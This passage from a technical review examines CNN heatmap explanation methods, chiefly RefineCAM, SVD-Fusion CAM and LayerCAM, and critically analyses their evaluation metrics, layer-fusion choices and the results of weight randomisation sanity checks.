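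Guided Grad-CAM got worse on all four networks. It already contains one multiplication by a sparse, pixel-level map, and multiplying several such maps may leave very little.

Refined maps scored best on three of the four networks. On the fourth, VGG11, DeepLift scored 0.54 and the best refined map 0.49. DeepLift works at the pixel level, by comparing the network's activations with those for a reference image, and doesn't require choosing a layer.

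The experiment also omits some obvious comparisons. The table shows results for shallow maps before and after refinement, but not for the deepest map alone. Refinement uses that map, so some of the improvement may come simply from including it. Domeniconi and colleagues also didn't compare RefineCAM with LayerCAM's own fusion or with Poly-CAM.

### How much of the gain is compactness?

Domeniconi and colleagues evaluate RefineCAM with ARCC, a score they also created. ARCC rewards maps with a low average value, and RefineCAM multiplies values between 0 and 1, which lowers the average, so the multiplication itself can raise the score.

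An extreme case shows how large this effect can be. A map whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a Complexity of 0.5. If its Coherency is 0.9 and its ROAD score is 0.7, its ARCC is 0.66. Multiplying four identical copies of this map adds no information and keeps the pixels in the same order, so ROAD is still 0.7. But the average value, and therefore Complexity, drops to 0.2. If Coherency doesn't change, ARCC rises to 0.79. This gain of 0.13 is nearly as large as that of Grad-CAM++ on ResNet18, the second largest in the table.

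Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, had already criticised two parts of ADCC, Complexity and Coherency, both of which ARCC keeps. They object that a map with few highlighted pixels is not always the best one, and that it is easy to construct meaningless maps with high Coherency. They proposed a different test, which alters the important pixels by tiny amounts chosen to mislead the network. Of the 16 methods they compared, SmoothGrad, which averages pixel-level gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored best. Because they used different networks and methods, their results don't contradict those for RefineCAM, but the choice of score clearly influences which kind of map scores best.

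The comparison of merging rules has the same weakness. On 100 ImageNet photographs, refined LayerCAM maps scored 0.74 with multiplication, 0.70 with the geometric mean and 0.68 with a third rule that is also sensitive to low values. Multiplication also came first for three of the other four methods. The exception was Guided Grad-CAM, which scored 0.15 with the geometric mean and 0.12 with multiplication. Domeniconi and colleagues suggest that multiplication filters out noise better.

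The geometric mean of $N$ maps is the $N$th root of their product. Taking a root doesn't change how the pixels rank, so both rules should get the same ROAD score. Multiplication's advantage of 0.04 must therefore come from Complexity and Coherency. Multiplication makes faint areas fainter, which may help somebody looking at the map. The comparison also omits the sum and the maximum, the rules that other methods use, so it can't show that multiplication is better than either.

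The figures are also hard to reconcile with the main results. In the main experiment, refined LayerCAM maps averaged 0.44 across the four networks and scored no higher than 0.64 on any of them, but the comparison of merging rules reports 0.74 for the same method and networks. The paper does not explain this gap, and a different sample of photographs is unlikely to account for it.

Domeniconi and colleagues could have avoided most of these problems by comparing refined maps directly with the known shapes in their synthetic pictures. They used those pictures only to evaluate the scores.

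## SVD-Fusion CAM: choosing layers by the size of the object

RefineCAM, LayerCAM and most other methods that combine layers require users to choose the layers. *SVD-Fusion CAM*, by Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, bases the choice on how many cells the object occupies. It also introduces a new way to weight the gradients.

### Counting cells

The number of cells an object occupies is the share of the image it covers, $\rho$, multiplied by the number of cells in the layer. For a layer $l$ whose grid is $H_l$ cells high and $W_l$ cells wide,

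$$n_l=\rho\,H_lW_l$$

The pituitary tumours in the study cover 1.41% of a brain scan on average, which is 0.90 cells on an 8×8 grid and 12.7 cells on a 30×30 grid. An 8×8 map therefore can't show the shape of a tumour this small. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recommend adding a finer layer when the object occupies fewer than about four cells of the deepest layer's grid.

Users can do this calculation before making any heatmaps if they know roughly how big the objects will be, which is realistic for tumours in scans but harder for a mixed collection of photographs. The object's share is measured on the image the network receives, so cropping a scan to half its width and height around a pituitary tumour would raise the count on the 8×8 grid from 0.90 to 3.6 cells. However, a network trained on whole scans might not classify the crop correctly.

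### Why four cells?

The threshold comes from a geometric argument about the pointing game. After bilinear upsampling, a single-layer map peaks at the centre of a cell, so it scores a hit only if the object covers the centre of the hottest cell. A small object can lie between the centres, and then no choice of weights can produce a hit. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that an object at least two cells wide and two cells high avoids this problem wherever it lies, which gives a threshold of 2×2 = 4 cells. They add that each cell of the deepest layer combines a 2×2 block of the grid before it.

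Four cells is best treated as a rule of thumb, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues themselves say it is not a theorem. Cell centres are one cell apart, so an object one cell wide and one cell high always covers a centre. An object two cells wide and two cells high also always contains one whole cell, which probably helps, because a cell that is half background mixes evidence from the object and the background. However, an object half a cell wide and eight cells long has an area of four cells but can lie entirely between two rows of centres and cover none of them.

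### The deepest layer at each grid size

Layers with the same grid size add little detail to one another, so Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues first choose the grid sizes they need. They then take the deepest layer at each size, because its features are the most closely related to the class.

*MalariAI* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) independently supports this advice. The study used EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, to classify blood cells in 64×64-pixel crops and explained its decisions with Grad-CAM++. In maps from the final 2×2 grid, 83.43% of the heat fell inside the blood cell's bounding box, but the box covered 83.40% of the crop, so the maps were no better than chance. Of two earlier layers with 4×4 grids, only the deeper one clearly beat chance, with 88.3% of the heat inside boxes that covered 83.5% of the crop. Since the two grids are the same size, the difference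 must come from the layers' features.

LayerCAM maps can also benefit from a middle layer. *Few-Shot Hyperspectral Aphid Detection via FastGAN Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares LayerCAM maps from four depths of an EfficientNet on synthetic images of infested leaves. The shallowest of the four marked small groups of aphids best, while the two deepest highlighted stems and the overall arrangement of the leaves. The comparison was visual, without scores.

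A finer grid does not help much if each channel has only one weight. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, trained networks to predict measurements of single brain regions, such as the volume of the hippocampus. They adjusted the measurements so that almost all the relevant information lay in that region, and counted a heatmap as correct if the region was among its three hottest. Averaged over eight measurements, Grad-CAM was correct in 38% of cases at the deepest layer, and in 23%, 14% and under 3% at successively shallower ones. There were exceptions, such as the hippocampus, where using the layer one stage shallower than the deepest raised the figure from 6% to 65%. SmoothGrad, which works at the pixel level, found the right region in at least 99% of cases for every measurement.

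### Simplifying the gradients

Like HiResCAM and LayerCAM, SVD-Fusion CAM gives every cell of every channel its own weight, but it simplifies the gradients first. It arranges them in a matrix $G$ with one row per cell and one column per channel. A singular value decomposition (SVD) then writes the matrix as a sum of patterns, sorted from strongest to weakest:

$$G=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top$$

Each pattern works like a multiplication table. The vector $u_i$ has one number for each cell, $v_i$ has one number for each channel, and $\sigma_i$ is the pattern's strength. The method keeps only the first $k$ patterns, which together form the matrix $\hat G_k$, and uses them in place of the gradients. With $A_{pj}$ for the activation of channel $j$ at cell $p$, the map is

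$$L_p=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j \hat G_k[p,j]\,A_{pj}\Big)$$

Take four cells and two channels. The first row belongs to a tumour, the second to its edge and the last two to healthy tissue:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}6&3\\2&1\\0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A single pattern reproduces these gradients exactly. Grad-CAM averages each column to get weights of 2 and 1. These weights balance the channels correctly, but Grad-CAM applies them as strongly to healthy tissue as to the tumour.

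Real gradients contain many patterns, and keeping all of them gives HiResCAM. Grad-CAM also amounts to using a single pattern, but one that weights every cell equally. LayerCAM does not belong to this family because it drops negative gradients, which SVD-Fusion CAM keeps.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues kept three patterns for brain scans and one for photographs, and results changed little for any number up to five. Keeping so few patterns discards most of the gradient. The strongest pattern accounts for 30% of the gradient's sum of squares at the deepest layer on the scans and 35% on the photographs, but only about 14% at the finer layers they used.

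### What the optimality proof covers

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that their weights are optimal in a specific sense. Suppose the activations change by a small amount $\Delta A$. The gradient gives a linear estimate of how much the class score changes, and the total heat of a map with weights $W$ changes by some other amount. The difference between the two is at most

$$\lVert G-W\rVert\;\lVert\Delta A\rVert$$

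where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squares. Among all weight matrices made from at most $k$ patterns, $\hat G_k$ makes this bound as small as possible. Grad-CAM's bound is never smaller than that of the best single pattern. The two are equal if the strongest pattern is uniform across the grid, as it is in a layer that feeds global average pooling directly.

The result concerns the worst case, so Grad-CAM may still come closer for a particular change in the activations. The result also relies on the linear estimate and covers only one layer at a time, before the final ReLU, so it does not support any rule for combining layers.

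The guarantee is also weak in practice because the method discards so much of the gradient. With one pattern on the photographs, the bound is about 81% of its value when every weight is zero, and about 93% at the finer layer.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues acknowledge that the proof also cannot be used to predict how well a map locates an object. HiResCAM uses the full gradient, so its bound is zero, yet SVD-Fusion CAM concentrated more heat on the objects even when both used a single layer. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the strongest patterns hold the spatially coherent part of the gradient, so keeping only these patterns concentrates the heat.

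### Brain scans, photographs and lift

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested their maps on two data sets with very different object sizes. The first is a collection of 6,000 contrast-enhanced MRI slices that Fateh, Rezvani and colleagues (2025), in *BRISC*, compiled from public sources. It covers three types of brain tumour and includes outlines checked by a radiologist and a physician. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used 859 slices with tumours and an EfficientNet-B1 that classified 97.9% of the test slices correctly. The second data set consists of 1,401 PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs with bounding boxes, for which they used EfficientNet-B0. The tumours cover 3.29% of the image on average, and the VOC objects 44.4%.

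The original sources did not identify patients, so some slices may come from the same patient. If so, the 859 results are not fully independent, and significance tests that treat them as independent overstate the certainty.

Besides the pointing game and IoU, the study reports lift:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{\text{share of the heat inside the object}}{\text{share of the image the object covers}}$$

A uniform map has a lift of 1. If a tumour covers 2% of the scan and contains 5% of the heat, the lift is 2.5. The highest possible lift is 1 divided by the object's share of the image, which is 50 for this tumour but 2.25 for the average VOC object. Nearly all the heat can be outside the object even when the lift is well above 1. The best method on the scans had a median lift of 2.31, but the median share of heat inside the tumour was 4.8%.

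Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used a search on separate training images to choose the layers, the number of patterns and the fusion weights. To fuse the maps, they rescaled each one to the range 0 to 1, enlarged it, and then averaged the maps using the fusion weights, whereas LayerCAM takes the maximum. The search gave the 30×30 and 8×8 grids with equal weights for the scans, and the 28×28 and 7×7 grids for VOC, with a third of the weight on the finer grid.

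The choice for the scans fits the rule. A typical pituitary tumour would occupy only 3.2 cells of the intermediate 15×15 grid, so 30×30 is the coarsest grid on which it occupies more than four. The choice for VOC fits less clearly, because the average object already occupies 22 cells of the 7×7 grid. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explain that many VOC objects are much smaller than the average.

### Fusion needs weights that vary by position

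To test whether fusion helps by itself, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied the same fusion to SVD-Grad-CAM, an existing method that also simplifies the gradients with an SVD but then averages them into one weight per channel. The table also includes three other methods. Lift is the median over images, and the other scores are percentages.

| Method | Lift, scans | Pointing game, scans | IoU, scans | Lift, VOC | Pointing game, VOC | IoU, VOC |
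|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, one layer | 1.65 | 19.9 | 11.8 | 1.53 | 89.0 | 37.8 |
| HiResCAM, one layer | 2.02 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 1.63 | 91.4 | 34.8 |
| LayerCAM, one layer | 1.67 | 30.7 | 14.7 | 1.37 | 84.8 | 39.8 |
| SVD-Grad-CAM, one layer | 1.63 | 20.5 | 11.7 | 1.54 | 90.0 | 37.5 |
| SVD-Grad-CAM, two layers | 1.47 | 18.7 | 10.0 | 1.46 | 90.5 | 35.1 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 2.19 | 25.8 | 14.9 | 1.72 | 91.2 | 29.0 |
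| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 2.31 | 43.3 | 15.4 | 1.71 | 94.7 | 26.1 |

Fusion lowered the pointing game score on the scans by 1.8 percentage points when each channel had a single weight, but raised it by 17.5 points when the weights varied by position. Dong and colleagues similarly found that adding maps from shallower layers made plain Grad-CAM worse and LayerCAM better.

The comparison probably favours SVD-Fusion CAM somewhat, because the search chose the layers and fusion weights for that method. SVD-Grad-CAM might have done better with a different pair of layers. But a finer grid also did not make Grad-CAM work well in most of the brain-region tests of Siegel and colleagues, so the choice of layers probably doesn't fully explain SVD-Grad-CAM's weaker result.

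The experiment leaves open whether fusion needs the SVD. HiResCAM's weights also vary by position, but the study included no fused HiResCAM maps. With one layer, the two methods were almost equal in the pointing game on both data sets, though the SVD improved lift from 2.02 to 2.19 on the scans. For placing the peak, fusing HiResCAM maps from the same two layers might work about as well.

### The pituitary tumours

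The three tumour types give a closer test of the cell count.

| | Glioma | Meningioma | Pituitary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the image | 3.86% | 4.66% | 1.41% |
| Cells on the 8×8 grid | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Cells on the 30×30 grid | 34.7 | 41.9 | 12.7 |
| Pointing game, one layer | 14.6% | 53.4% | 7.3% |
| Pointing game, two layers | 23.6% | 75.1% | 27.7% |

Pituitary tumours were the hardest to find with one layer, and fusion almost quadrupled the number of cases in which the map's peak fell inside the tumour. With Grad-CAM++, the peak fell inside the tumour in just 0.7% of cases. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues say their criterion predicts this failure, because the peak of such a coarse map rarely falls inside an object smaller than one of the map's grid cells, whatever the weights.

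The grid probably explains only part of the low score of 7.3%. A randomly placed square that covers 0.90 cells contains a cell centre 90% of the time. The tumours vary in size and shape, so the real ceiling is lower, but it is probably still far above 7.3%. LayerCAM scored 12.3% on the same grid. In many of the misses, the hottest cell must have been elsewhere in the scan. Even with the finer layer, which gives a typical tumour a dozen cells, the peak missed the tumour in 72% of cases.

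The improvement also doesn't follow the cell count closely. Fusion added 21.7 percentage points for meningiomas, 20.4 for pituitary tumours and 9.0 for gliomas, and pituitary tumours benefited most only in relative terms. Gliomas and meningiomas occupy similar numbers of cells, but the median lift of the fused maps was 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest a medical reason for this difference. Meningiomas have sharp borders and look fairly uniform, so the evidence for them is mostly inside the outline. Gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue, and the classifier may use the swelling around them. A map that correctly highlighted the swelling would then score lower. The cell count limits how precisely a map can locate a tumour, but it can't be used to predict which parts of the image the classifier uses.

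### Where fusion stops helping

On VOC, fusion raised the pointing game score by 21.4 points for objects that cover less than 5% of the image, but by only 1.0 point for those that cover more than 35%. Some of this difference was inevitable because objects in the largest group cover 64% of the image on average. Even a random point would usually hit them, so a good single-layer map leaves little room for improvement.

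The other two measures are more informative because they change sign. The table gives the difference that fusion made on VOC, in percentage points.

| Objects included | Pointing game | Heat inside the box | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +3.6 | −0.49 | −2.9 |
| Below 10% of the image | +14.5 | +0.45 | +1.5 |
| Below 5% of the image | +21.4 | +0.55 | +3.3 |

For small objects, fusion improved all three measures. Over the whole set, it improved the position of the peak but put slightly less heat inside the box and reduced IoU. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explain that a finer layer sharpens the peak but spreads the rest of the heat over small structures, and that for large objects the harm from this spreading outweighs the benefit of the sharper peak.

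When they restricted the test to smaller and smaller objects, the sign changed where the average object covered between 6.7% and 9.3% of the image. On the 7×7 grid, that is 3.3 to 4.5 cells, close to the predicted four. These averages suggest that the rule of thumb is about right, even though the geometric argument for it is loose. They do not give a precise cut-off for a single object, because each group mixes objects of many sizes.

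The scans seem to fit the same trend. Interpolating the VOC results to the average tumour size predicts a gain of 17.4 points in the pointing game, and the measured gain was 17.5. The match is probably partly luck, because the gains for gliomas and meningiomas differ so much even though the tumours are similar in size.

The low IoU of the fused maps on VOC is also partly due to how the study computed it. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues kept the pixels above half of the map's maximum and compared them with the bounding box. When a box covers 44% of the image, a broad map overlaps it better than a concentrated one. For objects below 10% of the image, the fused maps had the highest IoU of all the methods, at 33.3%.

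### LayerCAM with only its deepest layer

LayerCAM had the best pointing-game score of the eight existing methods on the scans, at 30.7%, and also beat single-layer SVD-Fusion CAM. Its peak was in the tumour more often than HiResCAM's, but a smaller share of its total heat was there, with a lift of 1.67 against HiResCAM's 2.02. On VOC, LayerCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in both the pointing game and lift. Its maps spread into the surroundings of the objects, which would explain why they had a low lift but a high IoU. LayerCAM's pointing-game score on the scans is weak evidence of a good explanation, because its maps hardly changed when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer.

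These results do not test LayerCAM's fusion, because Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran LayerCAM, like the other seven methods, on the deepest layer only. They wanted to compare all the weightings at the same depth, and they acknowledge that LayerCAM is meant for shallower layers. The pointing game scores of 43.3% and 30.7% are therefore for a two-layer map and a one-layer map, respectively. LayerCAM might also have improved with the 30×30 layer, since its weights vary by position, which fusion seemed to require. The study also does not test other multi-layer methods, such as Zoom-CAM or Poly-CAM.

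Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues read the activations before the network's own activation function, so some of them are negative. They blame this for the very poor results of XGrad-CAM, one of the eight methods. It may also have affected LayerCAM, where a negative activation reduces a cell's heat if its gradient is positive.

IoU hardly separates LayerCAM from the fused maps. On the scans their scores at half the maximum were 14.7% and 15.4%, and a paired test found no significant difference. The threshold matters much more:

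| IoU at a threshold of | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans, SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 16.3% | 15.4% | 7.3% |
| Scans, LayerCAM, one layer | 8.0% | 14.7% | 15.9% |
| Small VOC objects, SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 29.5% | 33.3% | 20.8% |
| Small VOC objects, LayerCAM, one layer | 19.8% | 31.1% | 32.7% |

LayerCAM's broad maps need a high threshold, and the fused maps need a lower one. With the best of the three thresholds for each method, the two would be nearly equal on both sets, at 15.9% against 16.3% and 32.7% against 33.3%. The new method may therefore help little in outlining small objects if the threshold can be tuned, although it places the peak much better.

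### Deletion and insertion

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also ran the deletion and insertion tests on 180 images from each data set. The scores are average areas under the curve, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

| Method | Deletion, scans | Insertion, scans | Deletion, VOC | Insertion, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 0.510 | 0.847 | 0.349 | 0.848 |
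| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 0.453 | 0.845 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| HiResCAM | 0.442 | 0.840 | 0.341 | 0.854 |
| LayerCAM | 0.492 | 0.806 | 0.371 | 0.813 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.823 | 0.361 | 0.837 |

LayerCAM did worse than Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on all four. This fits its design, which ignores evidence against the class, but LayerCAM again used only the deepest layer.

Fusion made the deletion score on the scans clearly worse and left the insertion score almost unchanged. If the fused map had found the tissue that the classifier relied on, removing its hottest pixels first should have lowered the classifier's score faster. It did not, possibly because the classifier also uses evidence outside the tumour. A map that peaks inside the tumour would then locate it better without necessarily explaining the classifier's decision better.

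Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues blame the deletion test instead. They argue that when the map is finely structured, the test removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing one solid patch, and that the altered scans are unlike anything in the training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that tests of this kind are sensitive to the size of the altered patches and to what replaces the removed pixels. But insertion also creates unnatural images, so it is hard to dismiss deletion and trust insertion. Repeating the deletion test with larger patches would show whether scattered pixels are the cause. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recommend the single-layer version to users who care most about deletion.

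## Does a LayerCAM map depend on what the network has learned?

In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also ran the weight randomisation test, which checks whether a heatmap changes when random weights replace the learned ones. Using 60 brain scans and their EfficientNet-B1, they first randomised only the classifier head, the final layer that turns features into class scores. LayerCAM's maps barely changed, even though the network could no longer classify the scans.

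### Sixty brain scans

After randomising the head, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised more and more of the network, working back towards the input. They repeated the procedure with five sets of random weights. At each stage they compared how the original map and the new map ranked the positions in the scan. The table gives the average rank correlation without its sign, so 1 means the order is either identical or exactly reversed.

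| Method | Head only | Back to a middle block | Back to a shallow block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 0.307 | 0.348 | 0.347 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 0.280 | 0.264 | 0.362 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |

Eigen-CAM's 1.000 follows from its definition, because it maps the strongest pattern in the activations without using the class score, so nothing after the chosen layer can affect the map. LayerCAM uses the class score, but its result was close to Eigen-CAM's.

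LayerCAM differs from HiResCAM only in setting negative gradients to zero, so that step must account for the difference between 0.265 and 0.920. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference, because the standard deviation across the five draws was 0.005 for LayerCAM and 0.025 for HiResCAM.

Values around 0.3 may mean that the maps are unrelated. The single-layer maps come from an 8×8 grid whose neighbouring cells tend to have similar values, so two unrelated maps can easily have a correlation of 0.3 or −0.3 by chance. The average uses absolute values, so these positive and negative correlations don't cancel out.

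Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues conclude that LayerCAM's maps depend largely on the structure of the image rather than on what the model learned, and they liken the method to an edge detector. The head-only result supports a weaker conclusion, that the map hardly depends on how the classifier uses the learned features. The convolutional layers still had their trained filters at that stage, so the map may depend heavily on the features themselves.

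Deeper randomisation also changes the filters, and LayerCAM's correlation then fell to between 0.55 and 0.58. These values were still well above those of the other gradient-based methods, so some of the similarity probably comes from the image. Even random filters respond differently to a head and to the dark background around it.

### Why positive weights give similar maps

The paper doesn't explain why dropping negative gradients has this effect. One likely reason is that a sum with only positive weights resembles the total activation, whatever the head's weights are.

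Suppose a layer has four channels and feeds global average pooling, so each channel has a single weight. The trained head gives the channels weights of 2, −1, 1 and −1, and a random head gives them −1, 1, −2 and 2. The table shows the activations at three places in a scan and the resulting maps before the final ReLU.

| Place | Activations | Total | LayerCAM, trained | LayerCAM, random | HiResCAM, trained | HiResCAM, random |
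|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 4, 3, 2, 3 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Skull | 2, 3, 1, 2 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Healthy tissue | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

LayerCAM uses only channels 1 and 3 with the trained head and only channels 2 and 4 with the random head. The two maps share no channels, yet both rank locations by their total activation. In HiResCAM, the negative weights cancel part of the total, and switching to the random head moves the peak from the tumour to the skull.

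The same happens on average with any number of channels. If the random weights $w_k$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of their positive parts is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. The expected LayerCAM map is therefore the total activation multiplied by a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(w_k)\,A^k_{ij}\Big]=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_k A^k_{ij}$$

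With signed weights, the expected sum is 0 at every cell, so maps from different random heads have no common pattern to converge on.

A large number of channels brings each individual map close to the expected one. Suppose each of $K$ channels has its own pattern plus a faint pattern that all channels share, such as more activity wherever the image is busy. If the shared pattern accounts for a fraction $s$ of each channel's variance across the grid, LayerCAM maps from two random heads have a correlation of roughly

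$$r\approx\frac{Ks+1-s}{Ks+\pi-s}$$

The last convolutional layer of EfficientNet-B1 has 1,280 channels, so a shared pattern that makes up 1% of the variance gives a correlation of 0.87, and one that makes up 5% gives 0.97. Although the trained head's weights aren't random, its map should also resemble the total activation unless a few channels dominate the sum.

This argument is only approximate for the network in the brain-scan test, because Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues read the activations before the Swish function, where they can be negative. A busy part of the image may then have large values of both signs, which partly cancel when summed. But Swish is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs, so the gradients there are small and LayerCAM gives those activations little weight.

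Grad-CAM++ also fits the explanation, since it too ignores negative gradients and had the second-highest correlation of the gradient-based methods after head randomisation. Correlating LayerCAM's maps with the plain sum of the activations would check the explanation more directly, but the paper doesn't report this.

### Randomising the whole network

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which proposes a mathematical framework for explanation methods, reports a more favourable result for LayerCAM on one of two networks. Its randomisation test used 565 ImageNet photographs. The researchers randomised every convolutional and fully connected layer of a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50, leaving only ResNet-50's batch normalisation as trained. They then compared the maps by rank correlation, keeping its sign, and by the correlation between edge directions in small areas of the heatmaps.

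| Method | VGG-16, ranks | VGG-16, edges | ResNet-50, ranks | ResNet-50, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | −0.011 | 0.052 | 0.266 | 0.145 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.072 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.180 | 0.129 | −0.502 | 0.151 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.277 | 0.424 |

On VGG-16, LayerCAM's maps from the trained and random networks were unrelated. On ResNet-50, LayerCAM's maps from the trained and random networks had a higher rank correlation than those of any other method except integrated gradients. But LayerCAM's maps kept little of their edge structure on either architecture when the weights were randomized.

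The VGG-16 result doesn't contradict the one for brain scans, because randomising the filters changes the activations. A map that simply adds up all the activations contains no information about the class, and randomising the head doesn't change it, but randomising the filters would probably change it completely. A low correlation after randomising the whole network therefore can't show that a map depends on the class. Showing that requires randomising only the head, but the study's published comparison covers only fully randomised networks.

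The studies also differ in other ways. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ignored the sign of the correlation, and even at their deepest stage they kept the trained weights in the layers nearest the input. Both choices tend to raise the score. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the activations are never negative because they come after a ReLU, so the argument about positive weights should apply more directly. A head-only test on these two networks would be a good way to check this.

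LayerCAM's 0.266 on ResNet-50 may come from a fixed layout that its maps for the random network share, rather than from partial survival of the original maps. The study also included LIME and KernelSHAP, which hide parts of a photograph and measure the effect on the score. Both gave constant maps for the random ResNet-50 because its output no longer depended on which parts were visible. If the last layer's activations were just as unresponsive, LayerCAM would produce nearly the same map for every photograph, perhaps with a layout that comes from the padding at the image borders. A layout with its highest values in the middle would correlate with the original map of any photograph whose object is in the middle. Grad-CAM++'s average of −0.502 over 565 photographs also suggests a fixed layout, since it is hard to explain otherwise.

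*Playing the Network Backward* also measures how much the calculation behind a map changes, for gradients and for a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The calculation can change almost completely while the map stays similar. Across photographs, the change in the calculation was nearly unrelated to the change in the map, with rank correlations between −0.19 and 0.16. Similarly, in the four-channel example, the random head replaced both of the channels that LayerCAM used, but the ranking stayed the same. The researchers still regard such a map as inadequate for debugging a model, since the map is all the user sees.

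### How much weight the test can bear

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that researchers rely too heavily on randomisation tests. Guided Backpropagation, a pixel-level method that, like LayerCAM, discards negative gradients, performs badly in these tests. But when Binder and colleagues took 1,000 photographs and blurred the patches each map scored highest, the class probability fell much faster with Guided Backpropagation than with plain gradients. A map that changes little under randomisation can therefore still pick out the pixels that matter. This is a weak defence of LayerCAM on the brain scans, because it also did worse there than Grad-CAM and HiResCAM in the deletion and insertion tests.

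Part of the problem is that a map of random numbers passes the test. It is uncorrelated with any other map, so it gets a nearly perfect score while explaining nothing. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this result for SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, and point out that this favours methods with noisy gradients. Noise is unlikely to explain why Grad-CAM changed so much more than LayerCAM on the brain scans, because the gradients there pass back through little more than the head and the pooling, and Grad-CAM also averages them.

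Randomisation may also leave much of the network's behaviour intact, and a faithful map should then stay similar. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer in the last stage of a ResNet-34. The shortcut around that layer still carried the signal, and the 1,000 class scores before and after randomisation were strongly correlated. This objection doesn't apply to the head-only result, because no shortcut bypasses the classifier head.

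Their objection about strong activations is closer to LayerCAM's case. Suppose a neuron multiplies its inputs by random weights with mean zero, and $n_L$ of the inputs are at least $K$ times as large as the other $n_S$. If the large inputs make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones match or exceed it is at most

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\Big(K\sqrt{n_L/n_S}\Big)$$

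For groups of equal size and $K=5$, this is about 6%. Regions with strong activations therefore tend to dominate a map whether the weights are trained or random, so even a faithful method will produce somewhat similar maps in both cases.

With signed weights, however, a dominant region may count for or against the class, and a random head can reverse its effect. LayerCAM removes everything that counts against the class, so a region with strong activations almost always has high values in the map. HiResCAM used the same activations in the brain-scan test, but its maps still changed a great deal, so strong activations alone can't explain LayerCAM's 0.920.

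Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a related result for Grad-CAM in a small network with one convolutional layer and random weights. If the layer has more than 20 filters, the expected heat is positive wherever the image isn't blank, and its guaranteed minimum rises in proportion to the pixel values there. This holds even in the half of the image that the network can't use. It happens because the final ReLU removes the negative totals that would otherwise cancel the positive ones on average. A single network's map can look quite different from this average over many random networks. LayerCAM discards negative values in every channel before adding the channels up, so even a single map follows the total activation.

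Binder and colleagues agree that changing a network's parameters should change the explanation, but they recommend using randomisation tests only to check whether it does, not to rank the methods that pass. By that standard, the difference between Grad-CAM's 0.330 and HiResCAM's 0.265 is no reason to prefer either method. LayerCAM's 0.920 does count against LayerCAM, although the evidence comes from one network and 60 scans.

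Binder and colleagues also suggest measuring the change only where the network responds to the image. For the brain scans, leaving out the dark background would show how much of the 0.920 comes from the outline of the head.

### What a sharp map can tell a reader

A hot region in a LayerCAM map means that the network's features respond strongly there and that some of them raise the class score. It is weak evidence that the region determined the classification. The map may still locate objects well, because a network trained to recognise tumours has features that respond to them, whatever weights the head gives those features. A finer grid shows more precisely where the features respond, but it doesn't make the map more specific to the class.

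LayerCAM leaves a cell blank if nothing there can affect the score, so it would correctly ignore the unused strip in the network that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built, although they didn't test LayerCAM. But a method can do perfectly on that test and still give nearly the same map for a random head as for a trained one.

Users can check a LayerCAM map by making a second one for a class that isn't in the picture. If the two maps look alike, they probably show general activity rather than evidence for either class. Users can also make a HiResCAM map of the same layer without another pass through the network. Where LayerCAM shows heat and HiResCAM doesn't, the evidence against the class is at least as strong as the evidence for it.

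A paper may use the name "LayerCAM" for a method that keeps the negative gradients. The LayerCAM formula that Zimmermann and Loho (2026) give in *Hidden Monotonicity* keeps them, which makes it HiResCAM. If their code follows this formula, their LayerCAM results are for HiResCAM, which reacted strongly to a random head.

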